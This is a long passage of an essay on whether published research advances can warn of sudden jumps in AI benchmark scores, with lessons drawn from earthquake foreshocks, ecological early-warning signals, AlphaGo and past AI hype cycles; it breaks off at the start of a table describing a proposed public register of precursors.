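Google DeepMind has based its safety planning on the expectation that broad jumps are unlikely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers put in more compute, data and research effort. They do not assume that progress will be smooth over time, because capabilities can grow much faster if these inputs suddenly do.

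The plan can tolerate some surprises, as long as no model goes from completely unable to reliably able in one step, surprises are rare enough to deal with, and each one is limited to a narrow skill. The chemistry jump would be tolerable, since it raises the score on a single benchmark from 34% to 59%.

Part of the argument for smooth progress is that large research efforts split a problem into many smaller ones, with thousands of people working on them. If all the parts are needed, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace each other, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, whose ups and downs partly cancel out. With 25 equal and independent contributions, the average varies only a fifth as much as each one does. This smoothing depends on independence, so it fails if one new method improves most of the parts at once.

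Shah and colleagues also note that large jumps were rare in older technologies, and they cite several studies of language models. One predicted the average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Another found that predictions of broad benchmark scores were off by up to 20 points when extended to ten times the compute. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step, and the two they describe each involved roughly ten times more training compute.

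An error of 20 points is large for a forecaster. A rise of 25 points on the chemistry benchmark would be 19 points more than the trend predicts, which is still within that error. Continuity in this sense makes a sudden gain in everything unlikely, but it is little reason to rule out the jump she is trying to forecast.

Outsiders also can't easily check the assumption, because they don't know all the inputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it hardly reflects the gain from GPT-4o to o1. That gain might look smooth to someone who knew how much reinforcement learning each model had received.

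### What automated research could change

The main objection to relying on continuity is that AI may take over AI research. Shah and colleagues accept that this could cause a large jump in capability relative to calendar time, but they think progress would stay smooth relative to its inputs, because automated researchers are one of those inputs.

Suppose the chemistry score rises four points each time the inputs double. If they double every eight months, the score rises six points a year, its current rate. If automated research made the inputs double seven times in one year, the score would rise 28 points. The forecaster would see a jump even though continuity held, because each doubling would still add four points.

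Whether research could speed itself up like this depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Shah and colleagues describe a simple model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

*rate of improvement = constant × (software efficiency)<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>*

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and β measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, each improvement brings the next one proportionally sooner, and growth becomes explosive. One study estimated the ratio λ ÷ β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests progress there would slow down. In four other fields the middle estimate was above 1, but the data were too weak to be sure that the true ratio was. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so it probably overstates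 how easily growth could become explosive.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR has tentatively attributed most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI assistance.

Shah and colleagues want AI to speed up safety work as well, so that preparation keeps pace. That could help with writing tests and monitoring models, but better research software wouldn't let a government stockpile protective equipment four times faster. Warning times would also shorten. The last of the four papers that preceded o1 was published 16 months before its release, and if research moved four times as fast, that gap would be four months.

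The forecaster's starting estimate of one in ten may also be far too low if AI is now doing much of the research. She based it on four jumps in forty periods, when people did nearly all the research. A likelihood ratio estimated from those same years would not correct the estimate.

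## Choosing precursors after the event

A forecaster can estimate a likelihood ratio only from past cases, and the easiest cases to find are famous jumps. She picks one and lists the advances from the preceding year that seem to lead up to it. This is retrospective selection, and it can mislead her in three ways. She may study only periods that ended in a jump. She may search so many earlier advances that some are bound to fit. And she may remember the past as more predictable than it was.

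Studying only jumps hides the false alarms. In the invented example of 100 periods, someone who studied just the ten jumps would find a run of advances before eight of them and might call runs a reliable warning. She would miss the 27 runs that were not followed by a jump, because nobody had a reason to write about those periods.

### Searching until something fits

Suppose a jump comes with no warning at all, and an analyst then looks through 20 unrelated sequences of earlier papers. Each has a 10% chance of looking like a warning by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is:

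*1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 88%*

On average she will find two. With five sequences the chance would be 41%, and with fifty it would be 99.5%.

A search that finds a precursor 88% of the time when there is none to find provides little evidence. Even if it always found a real precursor, its likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.88, or 1.14, which would raise a 10% chance of a jump to 11%. Bringing the chance of a lucky find back down to 10% would require a test so strict that a sequence passes it by luck only once in about 190 tries.

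An analyst can easily test 20 sequences. After the chemistry jump, she might look at papers on five topics (planning, checking, search, chemical data and chips), go back either six months or a year, and count either papers or record scores, which makes 20 combinations. The chance of a lucky find is lower than 88% because the combinations overlap, but she may not realise that she has tried so many.

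Earthquake research had this problem on a much larger scale. *Earthquakes cannot be predicted* (Geller et al., 1997) reports that people had claimed thousands of odd observations as precursors, from changes in groundwater to animal behaviour, but generally only after the earthquakes had happened.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Studying only cases that ended in a sudden change can also make a useless warning sign seem to work. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed this with simulated animal populations.

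The fallacy gets its name from courtrooms. In a California trial, a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the court convicted a man who matched it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. The prosecution had confused the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. If a description fits one person in a million, it fits about five people in a city of five million, and without other evidence each of them is probably innocent.

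Boettiger and Hastings argue that ecologists can make a similar mistake when they test warning signs on historical collapses. The theory behind these signs applies to systems pushed slowly towards a tipping point, such as a grassland with too many grazing animals. Near the tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements vary more and each is more like the one before. Increases in this variation and similarity (called autocorrelation) are supposed to warn of a collapse.

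The simulated population had nothing pushing it. Births and deaths happened at random, at average rates that depended only on the number of animals, *n*:

*births = 500n<sup>2</sup> ÷ (n<sup>2</sup> + 200<sup>2</sup>)*

*deaths = 0.5n + 180*

At these rates the population stays at around 500. If it falls below about 250, deaths outnumber births and it usually dies out. The formulas never changed during a run, so every collapse happened by chance, and there was no approaching tipping point to detect.

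The population collapsed in 266 runs. The paper gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, but the larger number fits its statement that about 1% of runs collapse. For each collapse, Boettiger and Hastings took 500 measurements from just before it, stopping while the population was still above the threshold. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a window of 250 measurements, then moved the window forward to see whether these statistics rose. They scored each trend with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of values and is +1 if the later value is always higher and −1 if it is always lower.

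The collapsed populations tended to have higher scores than a random sample of all runs. Many showed a clear rise in both signs, so an ecologist with only these 266 records would have concluded that the signs worked.

The bias comes from how a healthy population reaches the threshold. The population tends to return to 500, so it can fall to 250 only through a quick series of unlucky steps. During that series, each measurement is close to the previous one and far from 500, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. Choosing only populations that collapsed therefore selects the ones that had such a series.

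Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a mathematical model of a system approaching a tipping point to each of the 266 records, and correctly found no sign of an approach in any of them. They warn that this method may also be subject to the bias.

Another ecologist, Drake, was more hopeful and suggested that the pattern might predict chance collapses, since it appears before them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, responded with a second simulation, of a quantity that has only one stable value and always returns to it. The same rises came before its largest swings. The pattern is how a large swing begins, whether or not a collapse follows. Even while the signs are rising, the population is more likely to recover than to collapse.

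AI research could produce the same illusion. If a record score takes several good results in a row, the months before every record will look promising. But most promising months might still be followed by a disappointing result instead of a record.

A steady trend can also produce these warning signs. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated common forms of growth and decay that have no tipping point. They found clear warning signs in 11 cases, including one with ordinary exponential growth. The false signs disappeared when they subtracted the trend first. Many AI measures grow exponentially, so a forecaster should also subtract the trend and count only growth beyond it. Jäger and Füllsack add that researchers who look for warning signs and find none rarely get to publish, so the published record leaves out most of these failures.

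### Foreshocks

Seismologists have far more events to count than AI forecasters do. They call the largest earthquake in a sequence the mainshock and any earlier, smaller ones foreshocks, so the labels can change if a larger earthquake follows. In March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Japan, and seismologists called it the mainshock. Two days later, the magnitude 9.1 earthquake that caused the tsunami struck, and they relabeled the first one a foreshock, as the US Geological Survey explains.

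Nobody can yet identify an earthquake as a foreshock before the larger one happens. According to *The prognostic value of foreshocks* (Manganiello, Herrmann and Marzocchi, 2021), it is unclear whether foreshocks come from a different physical process than other earthquakes. If they don't, nothing about a small earthquake shows that a larger one will follow.

In hindsight, foreshocks seem to be an excellent warning. Live Science's *Most of California's Big Earthquakes Are Preceded by Ghostly 'Foreshocks'* describes a 2019 study in which Daniel Trugman and colleagues used a computer to find tiny tremors that earlier catalogues of Southern California had missed. Their new catalogue listed 1.81 million earthquakes over ten years. They picked out 46 of magnitude 4 or more and found unusually high activity before 33 of them (72%), starting three to 35 days ahead.

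Most earthquakes, however, are not followed by a larger one. USGS puts the chance of a larger earthquake nearby within a week at about 5%. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (1985) found a 6% chance of a larger one within five days and ten kilometres. According to the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ*, about half of California's biggest earthquakes had foreshocks, but about 94% of the state's earthquakes are not foreshocks.

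Trugman told Live Science that finding raised activity before most mainshocks is very different from saying that most raised activity signals a mainshock. His study began with 46 mainshocks, so it couldn't measure how often raised activity is followed by one. If the region had 1,000 equally unusual bursts of small tremors in those ten years, only about 3% would have come before one of the 33 mainshocks that followed raised activity.

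Even the 72% depends on what seismologists count as unusual. *On the statistical significance of foreshock sequences in Southern California* (2020) reanalysed the same 46 earthquakes with a different statistical method and found raised activity before only 15, or 33%. After allowing for natural variation in background activity over time, it found unexplained activity before 18%. In the magazine *Eos*, Chen summarises a later comparison by Khan and colleagues and writes that assuming a constant background rate gives the highest foreshock rates. The same assumption could mislead anyone counting AI papers, because their background rate is far from constant.

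Foreshocks may still contain a real signal. Herrmann and Marzocchi found some foreshock sequences in Southern California that the standard model of how earthquakes trigger each other could not explain. Seismologists can also use a weak sign honestly by giving a probability. When a swarm of small earthquakes began near California's Salton Sea, USGS gave a 19% chance that they were foreshocks of a larger one, according to Discover's *Trying to Forecast Earthquakes Near the Salton Sea*. It lowered the estimate once the swarm subsided.

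### What people wrote before AlphaGo

Once people know that something happened, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and they may remember their own forecasts as better than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The best protection is to read what people wrote at the time, and that record is unusually good for Google's program AlphaGo.

On 27 January 2016 Google announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion of the board game Go, by five games to nil the previous October. The president of the British Go Association called the win a "large, sudden jump in strength". In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in the world.

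Eighteen months before the announcement, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, rated the best Go programs as strong amateurs on the full board. Those programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing random games from it to the end and counting the wins. The method had brought rapid progress from about 2005, but progress had slowed. The three researchers hoped to improve it by adding a little knowledge of the game. They thought programs would eventually match the best humans, but gave no date and did not mention neural networks.

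Two papers in December 2014 reported advances in computer Go. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained a network to predict experts' moves. It got 44.4% right on one collection of games and consistently beat the established program GNU Go. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) reached 55%. Their network beat GNU Go in 97% of games without looking ahead, and it played as well as a leading tree-search program.

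The second paper also described the next step, which was to combine its network with tree search. Its conclusion, quoted in the forum post *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*, says that the network sometimes misjudged whether large groups of stones would survive, and that tree search was good at judging this. The team had already combined the two in a preliminary test and expected much stronger programs to follow. The person who posted the paper on the forum noticed the same possibility.

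Other programmers took up the idea in 2015. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage published the day before the match against Lee, describes their results. Within a few months, Facebook's best program rose two or three dan (the ranks used for strong players) to 5 dan. In January 2016 an experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly played at around 7 dan.

So a reader of the December papers had 13 months' warning before the announcement. Forecasts made in the years before the announcement vary widely. Brundage reports two, and Oremus's *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?* (2016) recalls one printed in *Wired*. The American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) quotes another from *MIT Technology Review*.

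| Date | Who | Forecast for beating the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in playing strength | Four years |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone | Perhaps ten years |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* | About a decade at the recent pace |
| December 2014 | *MIT Technology Review*, on Clark and Storkey's paper | "About to fall", with no date |
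| 2015 | Michael Bowling, who had worked on computer poker | Five years at most |

Yamashita's forecast was off by only a year, but this was partly luck. Brundage notes that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. Bowling's answer was also good, but Brundage described the conversation it comes from after learning of Fan's defeat. The magazine was right about the direction, but it would have been just as right if the win had come in 2019.

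None of these forecasts set a deadline as short as a year. Suppose someone had read the two papers at the end of 2014 and predicted that a program would beat a professional without a handicap within a year. AlphaGo did so in October 2015, but Google didn't announce the result until late January 2016, so the prediction would have looked like a false alarm when the year ended.

Later accounts describe the win as more surprising than these forecasts suggest. In a blog post written almost three years after the match against Lee, den Hengst recalled that most experts had thought such a win was a couple of decades away and that nobody seemed to know suitable techniques existed. Brundage had already complained that claims of this kind rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". People looking back can therefore exaggerate how surprising an advance was, as well as how well it was foreseen.

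Den Hengst then found a precursor in a 2012 book on reinforcement learning, which had discussed Go in a chapter about the future. Such chapters usually mention many possibilities, so it is less impressive that this one included Go.

The announcement made one part of the jump look bigger. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that the program's network predicted 57% of human moves, compared with a previous record of 44%. The 44% matches Clark and Storkey's result and leaves out the 55% that Google's own researchers had published with Maddison. Measured against that 55%, the improvement is two points instead of 13, though the comparison is rough because the teams may have tested on different games.

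Even a forecast page can make an advance look better predicted than it was. Five weeks before Google announced the win over Fan, a user of the forecasting site Metaculus posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015). The page now shows a 90% chance and the answer yes, but people could change their forecasts until 1 March, more than a month after the announcement.

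### Runs that no jump followed

We cannot tell from Go alone how often promising papers lead to a jump. We also need cases in which no jump followed, and the history of AI has several. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old forecasts on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risks.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, could point to a good list of advances: machines that played games, machines that learned to play them, and machines that handled abstract problems and ordinary language. He was convinced that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The forecaster would reason the same way from her three papers. Minsky's colleague Herbert Simon had made a more exact prediction in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

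Researchers found that methods which worked in simplified settings did not carry over to larger problems. Minsky's examples had looked like precursors of a jump in capability, but no jump followed. The same happened in machine translation. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

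The second run came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan started a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded with a research consortium.

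The ten years passed without intelligent computers. Whether the run was a false alarm depends on which jump people expected from it. Muehlhauser thinks most of the excitement was about useful specialised programs, not machines with human-level intelligence, and R1 was useful. A forecaster who used the evidence in 1981 to predict growing sales of expert systems would have been right for several years, but would have been wrong to conclude that general intelligence was close.

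People also select failed forecasts after the event, which makes the field look more foolish than it was. A well-known example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many errors in the article. But in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* finds that the typical answer was no more optimistic than those in recent surveys.

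Looking back, Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI persuasive, but he can't be sure he would have asked the right questions at the time.

A general sense of excitement is a poor guide even over short periods. When Brundage scored his own AI forecasts, his average squared error was 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time. He did best where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or a vague feeling that a subfield was "hot".

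Go's success and the failure of these two runs don't mean that a run has a one in three chance of leading to a jump, because people remember Go and early AI for how they turned out. A fair count must include every run that meets a rule written without knowledge of the outcomes.

### Precursors that are causes

Someone could reply that this applies only to coincidences. If an advance helped cause a jump, it doesn't matter when anyone noticed it. An ablation will give the same result whether an engineer chose the technique before the jump or ten years later.

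For AlphaGo, the reply is largely right. The network that suggested its moves first learned to predict human moves, as the 2014 networks had. Aja Huang and David Silver worked on both Maddison's paper and AlphaGo. Brundage reports that the program played better with its neural networks than without them. Given this evidence, it would be unreasonable to call the December paper a lucky find from a long search.

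Removing a part from a system shows only what that part did in that system. It doesn't show how often similar advances lead to a jump, which is needed to estimate a likelihood ratio. The rules in R1 were certainly a cause of Digital's savings, and R1 wouldn't have worked without them, but expert systems still weren't a good sign of approaching general intelligence.

An earlier advance may also contribute to a jump without being nearly enough to produce it. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program that Brundage knew of. By his reading of Google's results, the smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two had worked on Facebook's program. A reader of the 2014 papers could see that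 the method was promising, but not that Google would spend so much on it.

People can sometimes test a cause before the jump, which they cannot do with a foreshock. In 2015, anyone with a tree-search Go program could add a neural network and see whether it played better. Facebook's researchers did this, and their program gained several ranks. Their result would have been good evidence for the method even if AlphaGo had never existed. It was a reason to expect stronger programs soon, but it could not show that one would beat a professional by October.

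## How a warning method can be tested

A warning rule built by studying AlphaGo will always seem to predict AlphaGo. To find out whether the rule works, a researcher has to apply it to cases that weren't used to design it, and count its failures as carefully as its successes.

A researcher testing a warning method should define the jump, including its measure, size and deadline, before anyone looks for warnings of it. In the 1990s, geophysicists argued over whether a Greek team had predicted earthquakes from electrical signals. Luen and Stark (2008) recall in *Testing earthquake predictions* that participants in the debate could not agree on how many earthquakes the team had predicted. The researcher also has to fix the warning rule before she sees the outcomes, or she can keep adjusting it until it fits them.

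Then she needs negative cases, so that she can calculate a false-alarm rate. That term can mean either the share of quiet periods that set off a warning or the share of warnings that turn out to be false. In the earlier example of 100 periods, 27 of the 90 quiet periods had a run of advances, so the first rate is 30%. Those 27 were among 35 warnings in total, so the second rate is 77%. The first rate is better for comparing rules because it does not depend on how often jumps happen. People deciding how far to trust a warning need the second.

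Any rule can catch more jumps by warning more often, so a fair comparison caps the false-alarm rate, often at 5% of quiet periods, and counts the jumps each rule still catches. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) does this for ecological collapse and similar sudden changes, using records simulated from models of three data sets. With the cap at 5%, rising variance caught 25% of the collapses based on a simulated population, but only 5% of those based on an experiment with water fleas. In the water flea case, the sign was worthless, because it appeared just as often in stable periods (a likelihood ratio of 1). A method that compared how well a stable model and a collapsing model fitted the same data caught 61% of the first group and 34% of the second.

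A perfect record over a few periods without a jump is weak evidence that a warning rule rarely raises false alarms. If a rule raises none in ten such periods, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 such periods without a false alarm.

The researcher should also report the lead time, because a rule can correctly flag every jump but only as it happens. She should compare the rule with a much simpler one, such as always predicting the base rate.

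### What counts as luck

Some warnings come true by luck, so a researcher has to estimate how many would come true if the method were useless. This estimate requires a chance model, which describes the results expected from luck alone.

Earthquake researchers often test a fixed set of predictions by imagining that the earthquakes had struck at random times. To show how misleading this can be, Luen and Stark tested a simple rule. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, the rule predicts that one at least as large will strike within 50 kilometres in the next 21 days. In a worldwide catalogue of 2,013 such earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, it correctly predicted 85, or about 4%, not counting those that followed a larger earthquake nearby.

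They then shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times and left the predictions unchanged. The most successful shuffle gave only 48 successes. By the usual standard, the rule passed, with less than a one in a thousand chance of doing so by luck.

The rule passed the test because real earthquakes cluster and shuffled ones don't. The shuffling also left the predictions unchanged, although the rule would have made different ones if the earthquakes had come on different dates. Luen and Stark recommend leaving the historical record as it is and comparing a method's success with that of a simple rule. A useful weather forecaster, for example, should do better than a rule that predicts rain tomorrow whenever it rains today.

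The choice of chance model has mattered for serious claims too. One team, whose alarms each lasted five years, reported predicting four of the five largest earthquakes around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, with less than a 1% probability of doing so by chance. Luen and Stark point out that the calculation ignored the tendency of earthquakes to cluster in time.

AI advances also cluster in time, so someone could warn after every jump that another benchmark will jump within a year. This rule would probably do much better on the real dates than on shuffled ones. A forecaster who reads papers should have to beat this rule, since it requires no reading.

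### Forecasting when a small model learns to copy

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, applied nearly all of these requirements to one simple ability in very small language models, copying from earlier in a text. If a story mentions "Marta Oyelaran" and later says "Marta" again, a model with this ability can predict "Oyelaran" even if the name never appeared in its training data.

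After the name "Marta Oyelaran" has appeared in a text, two attention components, called heads, together let a model predict "Oyelaran" when "Marta" appears again. A previous-token head in an early layer labels each word with the word before it, so "Oyelaran" gets the label "Marta". At the second "Marta", an induction head in a later layer finds the word with that label and copies it. The induction head depends on these labels, so the previous-token head, which a researcher can measure during training, should form first.

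Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an invented language, changing only the random seed. A network counted as able to copy once it predicted repeated text better by a fixed margin at two checks in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The warning rule raised an alarm when the score for the previous-token head reached 0.10.

The networks learned to copy in almost the same order as they set off the alarm, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The alarm preceded copying by a median of 975 steps, about 15% of the time it took to learn copying. A published formula based only on the training settings would have given the same predicted time for all 30 networks.

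Howe also tried a rule based on the training loss, which is much easier to track than an internal component. To give this rule the best possible chance, Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. It ranked the networks equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one network the alarm came after copying had appeared. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone and reported that this was a mistake, because that measure made a rule with almost no lead time look as good as one with 975 steps.

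As negative cases, Howe trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm.

Howe then ran a blind test, predicting that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and putting the prediction in a public time-stamped record before training new networks. The prediction was right for all ten networks in a test with wider networks and less repetition, and for nine of ten in a test with a different invented language. Each test also included three networks that could not learn to copy, and none of them set off the alarm.

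Howe then tried to make the rule fail with a new "trap" language. In the original language, a previous-token head was of little use unless the text repeated itself. In the trap language, it also helped predict ordinary text. The head was still necessary for copying, but it now formed even in ten networks that could not learn to copy, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten.

Howe had also fixed a stricter rule beforehand, which required both the head and some early improvement on repeated text at the same check. It raised no false alarms in either language. In the trap language, it put the ten networks that learned to copy in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

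The length of the warning also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, the gap between alarm and copying became 2.27 times as long. The alarm's relative timing was steadier. Across 80 networks, it typically came 84% of the way to when copying appeared. A rule based on this proportion was right for all five networks in another blind test.

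In earlier experiments, Howe studied networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general pattern. The forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but this lead time fell sharply when Howe changed the training method. The change disrupted the same features that had kept false alarms down. AI developers also change their methods, as they did with reasoning models, so a rule tuned on older models could fail when people need it.

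Howe's tests are unusually strict, but they cover single training runs of small networks, one ability and a mechanism that researchers already understood. Howe worked alone and kept the record of predictions in a personal repository rather than with a third party. The stricter rule raised no false alarms in 33 networks that could not learn to copy, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 9%.

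Doing the same for a large model would be hard. A developer usually trains such a model only once, so there are no identical runs to calibrate a rule on and no blocked copies to test for false alarms. Nobody knows which component, if any, would give early warning of a skill such as planning a chemical synthesis. Even if somebody found one, only the developer could watch it form.

### Twenty indicators that made forecasts worse

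Howe could train more networks whenever the test required them, but someone forecasting a whole industry has only one history. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses an unusually detailed one, with about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. It follows 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, none of which is a measure of AI.

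For each capability, M'Hamdi and Jeong calculated the level that only the top 1% of a year's products reached. They counted an advance when the record for this level improved by a factor of more than about 1.26. They compared two forecasting models. The simpler one used four facts about a capability's own history, such as how much its record had recently improved and how long ago it last advanced. The other added twenty indicators from the surrounding market, including the number of products, turnover among the leading manufacturers, and whether a related capability had just advanced. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models only on earlier years.

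Each model's score was how often it gave a real advance a higher probability than a case with no advance. Guessing would score 50%. Adding the indicators lowered the score in 15 of the 19 years, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It also made the model badly overconfident. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 30%, an advance followed only 10.7% of the time.

More information made the forecasts worse partly because there were so few cases to learn from. The earliest models had as few as 55 training examples for up to 24 variables, and a model with so little data easily picks up coincidences. In 2016, almost a third of the values for the added indicators were missing, compared with 11% in the training data. In 2009 there were only four advances, so each one had a large effect on the score. But the added indicators still made the forecasts worse when M'Hamdi and Jeong left out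 both years, and when they used a more flexible model. The product records also lack prices, sales and buyers' needs, which may have more influence on when companies improve a component.

Even the simpler model had a slightly higher average squared error than a forecast that gave every case the same probability. Advances came in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or about 11%, and forecasting that probability every time would have given an error of 0.0975. The simpler model's error was 0.0980, and the model with added indicators had an error of 0.1048. Nobody could have known the exact rate beforehand, but a rough guess of 12% would have done almost as well.

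M'Hamdi and Jeong also examined 29 hand-picked capabilities more closely. When one of these advanced, an average of 79% of its three-year improvement came in the first year. So a forecaster who waited for an advance to begin would have missed most of it.

The forecaster with the chemistry benchmark has far less data, only four jumps in forty periods. If she fitted a model to twenty features of the papers published before the jumps, it would almost certainly fit the past well but fail on the next case.

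### From small models to large ones

AI developers can also train small versions of a model and try to predict how a large one will perform. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested this for pre-training loss. They fitted curves to the losses of models with 4 million to 34 million weights and checked the predictions on a model with 268 million.

The predictions depended mostly on how carefully the small models were tuned, by trying different values for settings such as the learning rate. Trying only four combinations of settings at each size revealed no trend. Trying 64 revealed a clear but imprecise trend, and trying 256 gave an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune. Only 8% of random combinations came close to the best result in the smallest models, compared with 28% in models with 134 million weights. A large model can therefore seem to jump ahead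 just because the smaller ones were poorly tuned.

Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder than predicting its loss. Lourie and colleagues found in earlier work that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and they warn that small errors grow when a researcher extends a curve to much larger models. The dispute over emergent abilities also shows how much the scoring rule can matter.

Some researchers try to predict abilities from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 31 models and 12 benchmarks that found a correlation of about −0.95 between loss and scores. But this method would have missed the jump to o1, which had the same loss as GPT-4o. More generally, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that scores in controlled experiments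 often follow a simple curve as compute increases, but that after post-training, models that used similar amounts of compute can differ widely.

Chance differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same ability appeared at a different moment in every run, so a developer would need several small models of each size to see the pattern. Forecasters outside the company usually don't have any of these models.

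### Forecasts from the research literature

The forecaster on 1 July can use only published work, and several recent studies have tested how well language models can forecast research from it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. It tests six models, each on advances that came after its training data ended.

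The best model, GPT-5.4, picked the method behind an advance from a list of options 79% of the time. Predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date was much harder. No model got more than 52.6% of those questions right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

The models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four months for the best and more than two years for the worst. This result is weaker than it looks, because the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an advance is equally likely to come in any month of the next four years, and so predicts two years. If the test includes the advance only when it comes in the first six months, that forecast will always look too late. Wu and colleagues also report that all six models did worse than a simple baseline, which always gave the average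 date of the advances in the test. Nobody could have known that date beforehand.

Wu and colleagues asked models a set of questions about the future, so nobody knew the answers at the time. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can use a computer, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted, though this is the result for only one question.

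Researchers can't reliably test a language model on older events by instructing it to ignore what happened. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models had an average squared error of 0.11 on forecasting questions from before their training data ended and 0.24 on later questions. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, with errors of 0.232 and 0.243. So if a current model seems to predict o1 from the four papers that preceded it, the prediction may come from training data about o1 instead of from the papers.

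Vague forecasts can also make a method look better than it is. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the recent papers in a field and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over the next few months. Another model then judged whether later papers matched. When the forecasts came from a short summary of the field, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 76% of cases, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, had at least one in 95%. Li and colleagues found that Qwen's ideas were broader but could not tell how much this explained its higher score.

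Language models do better at the narrower task of predicting which of two research ideas will score higher on a set of benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), ordinary models did no better than guessing, but a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons got 77% of 1,585 newer ones right. On 45 comparisons about language processing, it got 29 right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 22. A system like this could help the forecaster judge whether the January technique is better than its rivals, but not whether it is good enough to raise the score by 25 points.

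### A public register of precursors

None of these studies tests whether published advances give warning of jumps on AI benchmarks. A public register could test this by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. In the invented example, an independent organisation opens one on 1 July. It chooses forty benchmarks by a published rule, such as having at least three years of past scores and a best score below 50%. Every benchmark gets an entry, even if nothing notable has happened, so that the register includes negative cases.

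| Part of the entry | Chemistry benchmark, 1 July |
|---|---|
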